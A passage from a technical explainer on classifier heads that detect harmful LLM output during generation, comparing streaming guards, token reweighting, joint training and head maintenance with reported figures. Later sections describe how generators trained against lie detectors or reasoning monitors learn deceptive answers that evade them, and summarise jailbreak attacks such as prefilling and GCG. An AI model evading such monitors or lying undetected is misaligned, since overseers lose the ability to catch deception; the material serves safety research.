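Here y is the label of the whole exchange, ℓ is the cross-entropy at one position, and the weights aₜ add up to 1. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. A very small τ puts almost all the weight on the position that looks most harmful, and a very large τ spreads the weight almost evenly across positions.

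For example, an exchange might have four positions with averaged logits of −4, −4, −4 and 3. The head scores the first three positions as harmless and the last one as harmful. The table gives the loss for each possible label.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, low scores at the start and a high score at the end are what a streaming classifier should produce. Equal weights would still penalize the head heavily for the early scores, while the softmax weights give those positions almost no weight. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the softmax weights make the penalty for it about four times as large. The larger penalty is appropriate because a single flag stops the rest of the answer. Low scores everywhere would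 still produce a large loss on a harmful exchange, because the weights add up to one.

When the probe runs, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the window because it needs only its own previous value rather than the last 16 scores. An EMA with α of about 0.12 looks back as far, on average, as a 16-token window. Both methods delay detection. If the logits jump from −4 to 4 where the harmful part begins, the 16-token average reaches zero only after eight harmful tokens.

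Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. No classifier had been trained on exchanges from these people. Attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained with neither smoothing nor weighting. Adding either one lowered the success rate, and adding both lowered it most, to about 1.4% when the probe read every layer. Probes did worse when they read fewer layers or used windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens.

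The team also tried a loss from the first Constitutional Classifiers that takes the highest score so far as the prediction at each token. This matches a system that stops at the first flag, but only the highest-scoring position affects training, which can make the head hard to train. This loss did worse than the weighted loss, even when the team introduced the maximum gradually.

The 1.4% figure may be too low because an attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, even after the harmful part had appeared. The attacks were also a fixed collection, so nobody had adapted them to this probe.

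### Finding the token where harm begins

Another approach is to label each token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does this, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is a separate guard model with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion weights. Its classification heads are much like those on a generator, but they use the guard's own final layer. The guard can therefore check any generator's text, though every token has to run through a second model. One head classifies the prompt and another classifies each token of the answer. Both use the labels safe, controversial and unsafe.

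People often disagree about the exact token at which an answer becomes unsafe, so the team automated the labelling. They cut each harmful answer off at every token in turn and had several language models continue it from there. A version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete texts then judged the results. If it rated at least 85% of a token's continuations unsafe or controversial, that token became a candidate for the point where harm begins.

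This test alone would place the boundary too early, because models can continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. A large language model therefore also judged the unfinished text, without guessing what would follow. The first token that failed both tests became the boundary. That token and everything after it received the label of the whole answer, and everything before it counted as safe. In the example of the two chemical answers, the shared opening would count as safe in both.

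The guard flags an answer only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. On seven English test sets, the 8B streaming version, which judges unfinished answers, had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete answers. For each test set, Zhao and colleagues used the better score from a strict setting, which counts controversial text as unsafe, and a loose setting, which counts it as safe.

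To measure delay, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. The guard first flagged nearly 86% of these answers within that sentence. Another 569 examples also included the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is longer and less orderly than a normal answer. The guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of these examples. A user who could read the reasoning might already have seen several sentences of it by then.

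### Forecasting harm

The score of 0.5 that plain cross-entropy gives an ambiguous opening is a kind of forecast, since half of the training exchanges with that opening turned out harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues treat this as an error. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, make it the goal. Their guard model, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be:

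V(x, y₁…yₜ) = the expected harm score of the completed answer, given prompt x and the answer so far

Nobody can compute this expectation exactly, so the team approximates it by sampling. Four language models each write four continuations of the unfinished answer, and a guard model scores all 16 completed texts between 0 and 1. The average score is the training target for that position. With plain cross-entropy, the target depends on which answers are in the training set, often just one for a given opening. Sampling gives each opening its own estimate, so a generic first word such as "The" gets a low target if most continuations are harmless, even in an answer that later turns harmful.

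StreamGuard's forecast differs most from a boundary label just before the harm appears. An answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no dangerous information yet, so a boundary detector may still label it safe. StreamGuard should give it a high score, because most ways of finishing that sentence are harmful.

Like Qwen3Guard-Stream, StreamGuard reads only text and uses the rule of two consecutive flags. Kavumba and colleagues compared the two systems on the same 813 unsafe answers. A flag was on time if it came by the end of the sentence annotators had marked. The last column gives the false positive rate on harmless answers from XSTest, which share many words with unsafe requests. All figures are percentages, and Qwen3Guard-Stream uses its strict setting.

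| Guard model | On time | Late | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 88.3 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| StreamGuard 1B | 92.9 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 91.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| StreamGuard 3B | 92.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard 8B | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

StreamGuard misses fewer unsafe answers than Qwen3Guard-Stream at every size. At 8B, the two have about the same false positive rate, but the 3B StreamGuard flags more harmless answers than the 4B Qwen3Guard-Stream. On six ordinary test sets of answers, the 8B StreamGuard's average F1 is 81.9, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

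These figures are weaker evidence about timing than they seem, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the 813 answers. The test therefore contains few answers that begin harmlessly and turn dangerous later. A guard that flagged every answer immediately would also score 100% on time and would be penalized only for false positives.

The forecast also depends on how the team combines the 16 scores. When they used the highest score as the target, on-time flags rose to 95.1%, but false positives rose to 6.8%. With the lowest score, the two rates fell to 82.5% and 4.1%. The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. Training with continuations from Llama 3 8B alone produced 93.8% on-time flags, compared with 85.9% for Qwen2.5 7B alone. Because the forecast partly reflects how those models behave, the guard may stop answers that would have ended in a refusal if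 the generator in use is more likely to refuse than they are.

Speed is less of a problem. Kavumba and colleagues timed StreamGuard and other guards, which took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Even the slowest took slightly less time than Llama 3 8B needs to generate a token, so the verdict would normally arrive before the next token.

### Detection without token labels

Both of these guards need labels that take thousands of sampled continuations to produce. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that such labelling is unnecessary, because a guard model trained on complete texts must already build up evidence of harm token by token. To extract that evidence, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as violence.

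The team takes a collection of safe and unsafe texts, with one label for each text, and records the highest value that each feature reaches in each text. A feature j then gets the score

sⱼ = (mean over unsafe texts − mean over safe texts) ÷ (standard deviation over unsafe texts + standard deviation over safe texts)

Fang and colleagues typically keep the 32 features with the highest scores. At every new token, NExT-Guard multiplies each feature's current value by its score sⱼ, adds up the results and stops the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. Fang and colleagues call the method training-free because it doesn't train a classifier on token labels, but it still needs labelled texts, a threshold and a trained autoencoder.

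NExT-Guard's features come from the complete-text version of Qwen3Guard-8B. Its average F1 is 90.8 on three sets of prompts and 84.3 on three sets of answers, compared with 84.4 and 77.0 for the best other streaming guards. However, Fang and colleagues seem to have run Qwen3Guard-Stream in its loose setting. They report an F1 of 74.9 for the 8B version on the Aegis prompts, while Zhao and colleagues report 75.5 for the loose setting and 85.7 for the strict one. Zhao and colleagues' figures for the strict 4B version average 90.7 on the same three prompt sets, nearly equal to NExT-Guard's score.

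NExT-Guard's advantage on answers comes from a single dataset. It scores 88.8 on SafeRLHF, where the best other streaming guard scores 63.7. The two are nearly tied on Aegis2.0, and NExT-Guard trails 81.2 to 84.6 on BeaverTails. The team selected NExT-Guard's features using texts from public safety benchmarks. If these included SafeRLHF, the features may reflect that dataset's particular definition of "unsafe".

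Fang and colleagues also compared where each guard intervened in 300 answers with the first unsafe token marked by annotators. NExT-Guard's interventions were distributed much like the marked tokens, while Qwen3Guard-Stream often intervened earlier. The researchers take this as a sign that Qwen3Guard-Stream reacts to isolated keywords. They don't give a delay in tokens, and similar distributions don't prove that a guard intervened at the right token in each answer.

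An early flag counts as premature in this test but as on time in the one by Kavumba and colleagues. Which is right depends on what the guard does with harmless text. If an answer is going to be harmful, the user loses very little when the guard stops it a sentence early. But a guard that reacts to keywords will also stop harmless answers that contain them, and only tests on harmless answers can measure how often this happens.

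The team applied the same method to Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model not trained as a guard. The middle and late layers gave F1 scores of about 80 to 85, while an early layer did much worse. A generator's own hidden states might therefore support streaming detection, with no second model to run.

### Changing the next word

All these classifiers produce a score, which another part of the system then uses to decide whether to stop. DIRECTOR, the dialogue model from 2022, uses the score to choose the next word. At every step, its classification head gives each token in the vocabulary a number between 0 and 1, the chance that the text stays acceptable if that token comes next. Arora and colleagues combine this number with the token's ordinary probability from the language-model head:

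P(token) = (1/Z) · P_LM(token) · P_class(acceptable | token)^γ

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The power γ sets how strongly the classifier influences the choice of the next token, and γ = 0 leaves the generator's probabilities unchanged. With γ = 1, the formula uses Bayes' rule to give the probability of the next token, given that the text is acceptable. The developer can change γ without retraining, and the safety experiments used γ = 5.

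Suppose the generator is choosing between three words, the likeliest of which is an insult.

| Candidate | Generator's probability | Safety score | Result at γ = 1 | Result at γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.00003 |
| Neutral word | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Another neutral word | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The generator would still choose the insult about one time in seven at γ = 1, but almost never at γ = 5. The higher power also magnifies small differences between harmless words. The first neutral word was three times as likely as the second before the classifier was applied, and more than five times as likely afterwards.

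The formula changes the probabilities only when the candidates' safety scores differ. If all three words had a safety score of 0.1, the probabilities would stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the generator would keep writing. DIRECTOR can steer away from a bad word when a better one is available, but it can't determine that the answer should end.

Scoring the whole vocabulary at once makes the method fast. An earlier method, FUDGE, multiplies probabilities in a similar way but gets its safety scores from a separate classifier. That classifier must process each candidate word in turn, so FUDGE saves time by considering only the ten most likely words. PACER does the same and then uses the classifier again to choose between several finished replies. Re-ranking, a simpler method, lets the generator write several replies without steering and picks the one the classifier rates safest.

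Arora and colleagues compared these methods on a dialogue model with 400 million weights, trained on Reddit conversations. The prompts were abusive comments from Wikipedia discussions, and the unmodified model tended to reply with abuse. The researchers used a safety classifier to evaluate the replies, and they repeated the test with a model of three billion weights.

| Method | Safe replies, 400M model | Seconds per reply, 400M model | Safe replies, 3B model |
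|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 60.7% | 0.23 | 56.1% |
| Re-ranking | 74.6% | 0.25 | 66.6% |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.99 | 59.8% |
| PACER | 73.1% | 3.73 | 71.4% |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.32 | 86.2% |

DIRECTOR produced by far the highest share of safe replies and was nearly as fast as the unmodified generator. In ordinary conversation, replies from all the methods overlapped about equally with replies written by people. When the team froze the generator and trained only the classification head, the share of safe replies fell to 77.5%, so much of the gain depended on also training the shared layers.

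Re-ranking should have had an advantage, because it used the same classifier that judged the final replies. It still did clearly worse than DIRECTOR, probably because the generator often wrote no safe reply for it to pick. DIRECTOR also had an advantage, since its head learned from the same safety data as the classifier. Human raters were stricter than the classifier. In a sample of 150 exchanges, they rated 107 of DIRECTOR's replies safe (71%), compared with 54 of the unmodified model's. The improvement is real, but the 90% figure overstates how safe DIRECTOR's replies were.

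Ordinary training adjusts only the score of the word that comes next, so most of the vocabulary gets little guidance. In a variant, the team also trained the head to score every unlabeled word near 0.5, and the share of safe replies rose to 93.3%.

### When the score is wrong

A system can use a safety score to withhold an answer, stop it midway or change its words. The choice depends partly on how a wrong score would affect the user.

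If a company withholds answers until the check is complete, a false alarm leaves someone with a legitimate question without an answer, though they at least know this and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. If the classifier misses a harmful answer, the user receives all of it. Every user also has to wait, because no text can appear until the generator has finished.

If the classifier can stop a response midway, the user doesn't have to wait for the full response to be checked. But a false alarm then leaves a partial answer, which can be worse than none if the missing part contained a warning. If the classifier flags a harmful response late, the user keeps whatever has already appeared. That may matter little for an insulting rant, but a dangerous recipe could already have listed its ingredients.

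A streaming classifier also has many chances to be wrong. If each token had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers would be cut short. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms on whole answers.

The system can also go back and try again. Zhao and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, a framework that holds the latest 40 tokens in a buffer. CARE removes any text the guard flags and steers the generator towards a safer version, with up to five attempts. On adversarial prompts, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that a larger Qwen model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The larger model also rated the answers as better written, although its ratings may be biased towards safe answers. Users waited for 70 extra tokens on average. With this method, a false alarm causes a short pause and perhaps a more cautious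 answer.

Reweighting never produces a refusal or a broken-off sentence, but its mistakes are hard to notice. Suppose the correct word in a medical answer has a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one has 0.1. If the classifier gives the correct word a safety score of 0.5 because it sounds dangerous, and gives the wrong one 0.9, reweighting with γ = 5 lowers the correct word's probability to 0.32. The user may then see a fluent but wrong answer and have no reason to suspect the safety system. Reweighting also changes the probabilities at every word of every conversation, while withholding and stopping affect only the conversations that the classifier flags.

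DIRECTOR's replies show a milder form of this problem. They tend to be conciliatory and sometimes don't fit the conversation. When one commenter said he would stop editing Wikipedia and called someone unfit to be an administrator, the model began its reply with "Thank you for the offer". Arora and colleagues also found that the quality of ordinary replies fell steadily as they increased γ.

Reweighting therefore makes most sense for faults such as insults, where a milder word is nearly always available and a slightly bland reply does no harm. When a user asks for weapon instructions, every likely next word may continue them, so the safe response is to stop.

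## Training the head and the generator together

A head on frozen layers has to use hidden states that were trained for predicting text. Joint training also adjusts those hidden states to fit the safety labels. The head may then detect more unsafe content, but the changes affect everything the generator writes, including answers unrelated to safety.

### Which weights each loss moves

As in DIRECTOR, the dialogue model that picks its words with the help of a safety head, the joint loss adds a generation loss and a weighted classification loss. With λ as the weight, it is

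L = L_gen + λ · L_class

Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The weights fall into three groups: θ in the shared layers, u in the language-model head and v in the classification head. With a step size of η, the updates are

θ ← θ − η (∇L_gen + λ ∇L_class)

u ← u − η ∇L_gen

v ← v − η λ ∇L_class

Each head learns only from its own loss, while the shared layers learn from both. If the developer freezes the generator, training updates only the safety head, so the generator gives every word the same probability as before, however badly the head's training goes. The choice of λ, the weight on the safety loss, also matters much less, because it only rescales the head's steps.

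### When the gradients conflict

Suppose the shared layers contain just two weights. The generation gradient is (3, 1) and the classification gradient is (−2, 2), so the two losses call for opposite changes to the first weight. The combined gradient is (3 − 2λ, 1 + 2λ). For a small step, the change in each loss is −η times the dot product of its own gradient with the combined one:

change in L_gen ≈ −η [3(3 − 2λ) + (1 + 2λ)] = −η (10 − 4λ)

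change in L_class ≈ −η [−2(3 − 2λ) + 2(1 + 2λ)] = −η (8λ − 4)

The generation loss falls only if λ is below 2.5, and the classification loss falls only if λ is above 0.5. The table gives the changes in multiples of η.

| λ | Combined gradient | Change in generation loss | Change in classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.8, 1.2) | −9.6 | +3.2 |
| 0.5 | (2, 2) | −8 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 3) | −6 | −4 |
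| 2.5 | (−2, 6) | 0 | −16 |
| 4 | (−5, 9) | +6 | −28 |

Some value of λ lowers both losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The trouble is that the right range keeps moving. As the head makes fewer mistakes, its gradient shrinks. If it shrank to (−0.2, 0.2), the range would become 5 to 25, and a λ of 1 that had worked well would now let the generation loss undo some of what the shared layers had learned about safety. (The classification loss as a whole could still fall, because the head's own weights keep learning.)

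Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, propose a remedy that changes the gradients themselves. When two gradients g and c have a negative dot product, their method, PCGrad, removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

g′ = g − (g · c / ‖c‖²) c

In the example, g · c = −4 and ‖c‖² = 8, so the generation gradient becomes (3, 1) + 0.5 × (−2, 2) = (2, 2). This vector is perpendicular to the classification gradient (−2, 2), so a small step along it leaves the classification loss unchanged. The same operation turns the classification gradient into (−0.8, 2.4), which is perpendicular to the generation gradient (3, 1). An update that uses both projected gradients lowers the generation loss by 8η and the classification loss by 6.4λη, for any positive λ. PCGrad doesn't change gradients that don't conflict.

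Conflict doesn't always call for surgery, though. Yu and colleagues point out that adding up conflicting gradients still lowers the total loss. They expect real damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply, so that a step gains less on the dominant task than its slope promised and costs the other task more. Their proof that PCGrad beats an ordinary step requires all of these conditions, along with a large enough step. One part of it compares the cosine of the angle between the gradients with their similarity in size:

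cos φ ≤ −2‖g‖‖c‖ ÷ (‖g‖² + ‖c‖²)

The example fails this test because the cosine is −0.45 and the right-hand side is −0.99. If one gradient were ten times as long as the other, the right-hand side would be −0.20 and the example would pass.

Yu and colleagues report large gains from PCGrad on image tasks and in reinforcement learning, where success rates rose by more than 30 percentage points. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad's long-run behaviour is hard to analyse because the method has no clear objective at each step. A more practical problem for a safety head is that PCGrad treats both tasks equally, while a developer who has spent heavily on training the generator may want to give it priority.

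### Interference in practice

Researchers have studied this problem longest in reinforcement learning, where a policy head and a value head often share one network. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) names two drawbacks of sharing. First, the two losses must be weighted against each other, and even with well-chosen weights, one task may interfere with the other. Second, both tasks must train on the same data equally often, although the value head benefits from many more passes than the policy does.

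Their method alternates between two phases. In the first, the policy and the value function train in separate networks. In the second, the policy network learns to predict value through an extra head, with the loss

L = L_value + β · KL(old policy, new policy)

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so the second term keeps the policy's choices close to what they were. The policy network learns features useful for predicting value with little change to its behaviour. In nearly all of 16 video-game environments, the method needed less experience to learn than PPO, the standard shared-network method, even though the team had tuned PPO's relative weight to be nearly optimal.

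Performance suffered when the second phase came too often, which the researchers attributed to interference with the policy. But sharing features was also critical in these games, so separating the two tasks entirely would not have solved the problem. A version with a single network, which needs less computing power, did almost as well. During the first phase, it blocks the value head's gradient from reaching the shared layers, much like a safety head on a frozen generator. During the second, it lets the gradient through. *DNA* (2022) builds on the same idea, using separate networks for the two tasks and a constrained transfer of knowledge from the value network to the policy network.

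For language models, the DIRECTOR experiments by Arora and colleagues compare joint training with training the head on a frozen generator. On toxic prompts, joint training produced far more safe replies. It also reduced repetition. On a measure where lower is better, ordinary GPT-2 scored 75, the frozen version 34 and the jointly trained versions 23 to 25. Joint training made little difference to contradictions, with an independent classifier accepting 92.1% of replies after joint training and 91.4% with frozen layers. Apparently, contradictions were already easy to detect from the existing hidden states, while toxicity was much less so.

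Joint training made the language-model head only slightly worse at predicting text, and only in some experiments. For the safety model, Arora and colleagues weighted the classification loss at only 0.2. They suspect that the two tasks compete for the model's limited capacity, and that larger models might not have the problem. They also found in preliminary tests that a frozen generator does better if the classifier head has some layers of its own, so part of the advantage of joint training may be that it gives the classifier more weights to train.

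### A classification task that makes refusals firmer

Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue the opposite, that a second task helps the generator. They argue that in ordinary safety training, a model has to learn to recognise harmful requests as a by-product of learning how to answer. The safety signal gets mixed up with lessons about tone, style and phrasing, and a clever prompt can overwhelm it. They therefore train the model to classify explicitly.

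The design adds a special token at the start of the input, and a classification head reads the hidden state at that position, to avoid training the same token for both classification and text prediction. Attention masks separate the tasks further. While the model learns from general text, the special token can attend to all the other tokens, but they can't attend to it, so text prediction works as before. During safety training, the answer can attend to the special token, which attends only to the user's request. The classification loss has a weight of 0.01 in the first stage and 0.1 or 0.01 in the second.

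When the model is in use, it recomputes the special token as the answer grows, usually using only the ten latest tokens. If the head classifies the request as harmful, or later returns a few verdicts of "harmful" in a row, the system inserts "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and lets the model continue from there.

Li and Kim trained Llama2-7B this way on 29,600 requests, half of them malicious, after a first stage of training on Wikipedia text. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. A prefilling attack starts the model's answer with a compliant phrase, GCG searches for a string of characters that stops the model from refusing, and DeepInception hides the request in nested fictional scenes.

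| Attack | Fine-tuning on the same data | Fine-tuning plus preference training | Official Llama2 chat model | With the classification task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prefilling | 92.7 | 12.1 | 39.6 | 0.4 |
| GCG | 41 | 14 | 28 | 0 |
| DeepInception | 38 | 0 | 36 | 2 |

The biggest improvement is against prefilling attacks. Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model that appears to have already agreed to a request tends to keep answering. A head that keeps checking the recent text can interrupt the answer.

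Adding the task to Mistral-7B after its chat training changed its scores on general tests very little. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, fell from 7.56 to 7.38. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, it fell from 59.1% to 58.2%, while its score on school mathematics rose from 41.1% to 41.8%. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 92% to 0.4%, though DeepInception still worked in 10% of cases.

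These results show that joint training needn't ruin a generator, but they are much weaker evidence that it was necessary. Removing either the special attention rules or the inserted refusal clearly made attacks succeed more often, so the improvement comes from a combination of changes. Li and Kim didn't test a head on frozen layers with the same repeated checks and inserted refusal, which would settle whether joint training was needed. They also measured safety only by attack success. None of their general tests targets harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the model could have become far more likely to refuse those without affecting the scores.

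Both of their generators date from 2023. More recent projects train safety heads together with newer kinds of models, such as reasoning models and audio and video generators, but a clean comparison between joint and frozen training on a frontier model is hard to find. *Safe Transformer* (2026) freezes its generator, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in the first of two training stages, while a small added encoder learns to classify 36,000 prompts using the output of the model's lower layers. The encoder separates safe from unsafe test prompts almost perfectly, but it may partly have learned to tell datasets apart, since all the safe prompts came from one dataset and all the unsafe ones from another.

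### Branching off instead

Companies that run large models have reasons to avoid joint training even where it works. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered training Anthropic's main model to classify text alongside its usual work and decided against it. Joint training could have side effects on the model's performance, and it would make the safety system harder to patch, because every fix would mean changing the model itself. It would also complicate an already complex training process.

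How easily the classifier can be patched probably matters most. Suppose attackers find a new way to disguise requests about weapons. If the head was trained separately, the developer adds examples of the disguise to the training set, retrains the head and replaces a small file. After joint training, the same fix changes the shared layers, so the developer has to retest the model on coding, translation and everything else customers use it for. Krishna and colleagues, writing about safety training in general, consider it highly impractical to retrain and redeploy a full model each time a threat or a policy changes.

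Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead retrain a copy of the last layer, which avoids these problems. The generation loss and the classification loss share no trainable weights, so they cannot conflict. This classifier performed nearly as well as a fully retrained copy of the model, so joint training has little room to do better on that task.

This seems to conflict with DIRECTOR, whose frozen version did clearly worse on toxicity. But in that version, the head was one linear layer on a model with 400 million weights, whereas Anthropic's classifier had a whole trainable layer on a far larger model. A small generator may not represent everything the head needs, so a developer of small models might still have a reason to train jointly, unless a somewhat larger head solves the problem.

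One advantage of joint training remains, since a branch that only classifies can't make the generator's own answers safer. Krishna and colleagues address this with a side network that proposes its own scores for the next word. The system mixes the two sets of scores before the softmax:

P(next word) = softmax[κ · z_generator + (1 − κ) · z_side]

At κ = 1 the generator works as if the side network didn't exist. A second side network switches the mixing on only when it classifies the prompt as unsafe. This combination improved the safety score on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, by 93% and kept 98% of the original performance on MT-Bench. Standard safety fine-tuning lost eight percentage points more of that performance. The generator's weights never change, so the developer can adjust κ or replace either side network at any time. However, if the classifier wrongly flags a safe prompt,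 the answer changes.

### Looking after a head when the generator changes

Freezing the generator while the head trains keeps that training from changing the generator. But when the generator is next updated, the head applies its old weights to changed hidden states. How much this harms the head's performance depends on the direction of the change. Suppose the line from the average harmless hidden state to the average harmful one turns by an angle θ and keeps its length. For a head that points along the old line, the separation between the two groups is then cos θ times the old distance, which is 96% of it at 17° and still 82% at 35°.

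Marios Tsatsos measured angles in this range in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained heads on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like the training set, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources. In the reasoning models, directions unrelated to safety rotated about as much as the safety direction, so the fine-tuning hadn't disturbed the safety direction in particular.

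This helps anyone who has to maintain a head, but it has limits. All the successors kept the architecture of their base model. Tsatsos also wanted to test models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but the available ones had barely changed from their bases, so they couldn't show whether a head still works after a substantial change. If the developer moves to a new base model, there is no reason to expect the old directions to mean anything, and the hidden states may have a different length.

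An update can also make the threshold wrong without changing the AUROC. Suppose the raw scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3.1 above their average, so the head flags 0.1% of them. If an update adds 0.8 to the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, the AUROC stays the same because the ranking does, but the head now flags 1.1% of harmless prompts.

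How well a head works also depends on which token it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested how well heads could read information about who wrote a text in base models and their post-trained versions. At the tokens of the text itself, heads carried over from base to post-trained models with little loss. At the last position before the answer, four of six model families showed a decline on at least one set of texts, even though the researchers had trained a fresh head for each version. So post-training had made the information itself harder to read at that position. The study tested authorship rather than harm, but safety heads that read the end of the prompt may have the same problem, and scores there also tend to follow the model's decision to refuse.

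Some heads stay accurate longer than others as the language model continues to train. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), the heads predict how well a model will do on benchmarks while it is still training. One type, trained at step 200,000, kept an AUROC of about 0.75 up to the final version of the model. Another, which uses small add-on weight matrices called LoRA, fell from 0.67 to 0.56, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

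A developer therefore has to retest a head after every update to the generator, even if the update was unrelated to safety. A fixed set of labelled examples shows whether the head still ranks harmful text above harmless text, and a sample of ordinary traffic shows where to set the threshold. If the ranking has got worse, refitting a linear head takes little compute, though the updated generator first has to process all the training examples again. Joint training doesn't avoid this work, because later training on the generation loss alone can change the shared representations that the head learned to use.

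### Rewarding the generator for a low score

In joint training, the classification loss rewards correct scores. A developer could instead reward the generator for low ones:

reward = task reward − β · score

Training with this penalty may not remove harmful behaviour from the model, because the penalty depends only on the head's score, and the score can fall while the behaviour stays the same.

In a simple example, the hidden state has two numbers. The classifier head reads only the first, so its weight vector is w = (1, 0). The language-model head adds the two numbers, and a high sum makes a harmful answer likely.

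| | Hidden state | Head's score | Tendency towards a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| The behaviour stops | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Only the representation changes | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |

The penalty disappears in both lower rows. If the task reward is higher for the harmful answer, perhaps because raters like a reassuring lie, the bottom row has the highest total reward. The old head can no longer detect the problem, but a new head trained on the new hidden states would learn w = (0, 1) and detect it. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so information can move to many directions that don't affect a given head's output.

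Developers often add a KL penalty that keeps the generator's word probabilities close to those of a reference model. This doesn't prevent the outcome in the bottom row, because the probabilities there are the same as before training. The penalty helps only when the reference model behaves well. If the reference model is inclined to give the harmful answer, the penalty even discourages the outcome in the middle row.

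The generator can also evade a head without changing how it represents text, by learning to write a different kind of harmful answer that even the original model would represent as (0, 2). Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and its AI assistant can either admit this to the chief financial officer or deny it.

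The lie detector is a linear head on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It helps label the training data, where a lie it misses gets a reward of 2, the truth gets 1, and a lie it catches gets −1. The generator then trains on preferences based on these rewards. The detector always reads the original model's activations, so the generator can't evade it by changing its own hidden states and has to write lies that the detector misses.

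If the detector caught a share q of lies at random, a lie would earn on average

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

which exceeds the reward for the truth only if q is below one third. A detector that caught 65% of lies would make lying nearly worthless, at 0.05. But detectors don't miss at random. Cundy and Gleave note that theirs relies to some extent on the syntax of an answer, and a generator that finds a kind of lie the detector reliably misses earns 2 every time.

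Whether the generator learns to tell such lies depends on the training method. GRPO rewards the model for answers it writes itself, and some of the resulting models lied in more than 85% of their answers while evading the detector. DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, which gives the model little chance to explore, and the share of such lies stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. GRPO also produced honest models when the detector caught enough of the lies, or when a strong KL penalty kept the generator close to an honest reference model.

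The detector's true positive rate rose from about 35% with no false alarms to 99.8% when the researchers accepted a false positive rate of 25%. In their scheme, each alarm sends an answer to an expensive human reviewer, so a company would be tempted to save money by choosing less sensitive settings, which make evasion more likely. The models were also small, with at most eight billion weights, and had already received honesty training.

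Earlier work that Cundy and Gleave review fits the same pattern. Baker and colleagues penalised a reasoning model whenever a monitor found a plan to cheat in its written reasoning, and the reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor. Papadatos and Freedman used a linear head to choose among several finished answers, which reduced flattery. Choosing among a few answers optimises against the head much less than thousands of training steps do.

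A newer proposal rewards agreement between a head and an outside judge. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) scores the safety of a reasoning model's hidden states, p_z, and has a separate evaluator score the safety of its final text, p_y. The reward is

R = 1 − |p_z − p_y|

A model whose answer looks safe (p_y = 1) while its hidden states look unsafe (p_z = 0.3) gets a reward of only 0.3. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, this reward rules out models that combine unsafe internal reasoning with safe answers. But the proof defines "unsafe internal reasoning" by the head's score. A generator could therefore raise p_z to 1 and get the full reward without changing its reasoning, by moving the relevant information to where the head doesn't read it.

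## Where a head fails because it depends on the generator's representation

A head is worth adding only if the hidden states contain information about harm that the generator's behaviour doesn't already show. If a model refused every request that it represented as harmful, a head on its layers could flag only prompts that the model would refuse anyway. But models often answer requests that they would classify as harmful if asked. A head can flag these requests only if the layers represent the harm in a form that it can read, and they may not.

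### Requests that a model classifies as harmful and answers anyway

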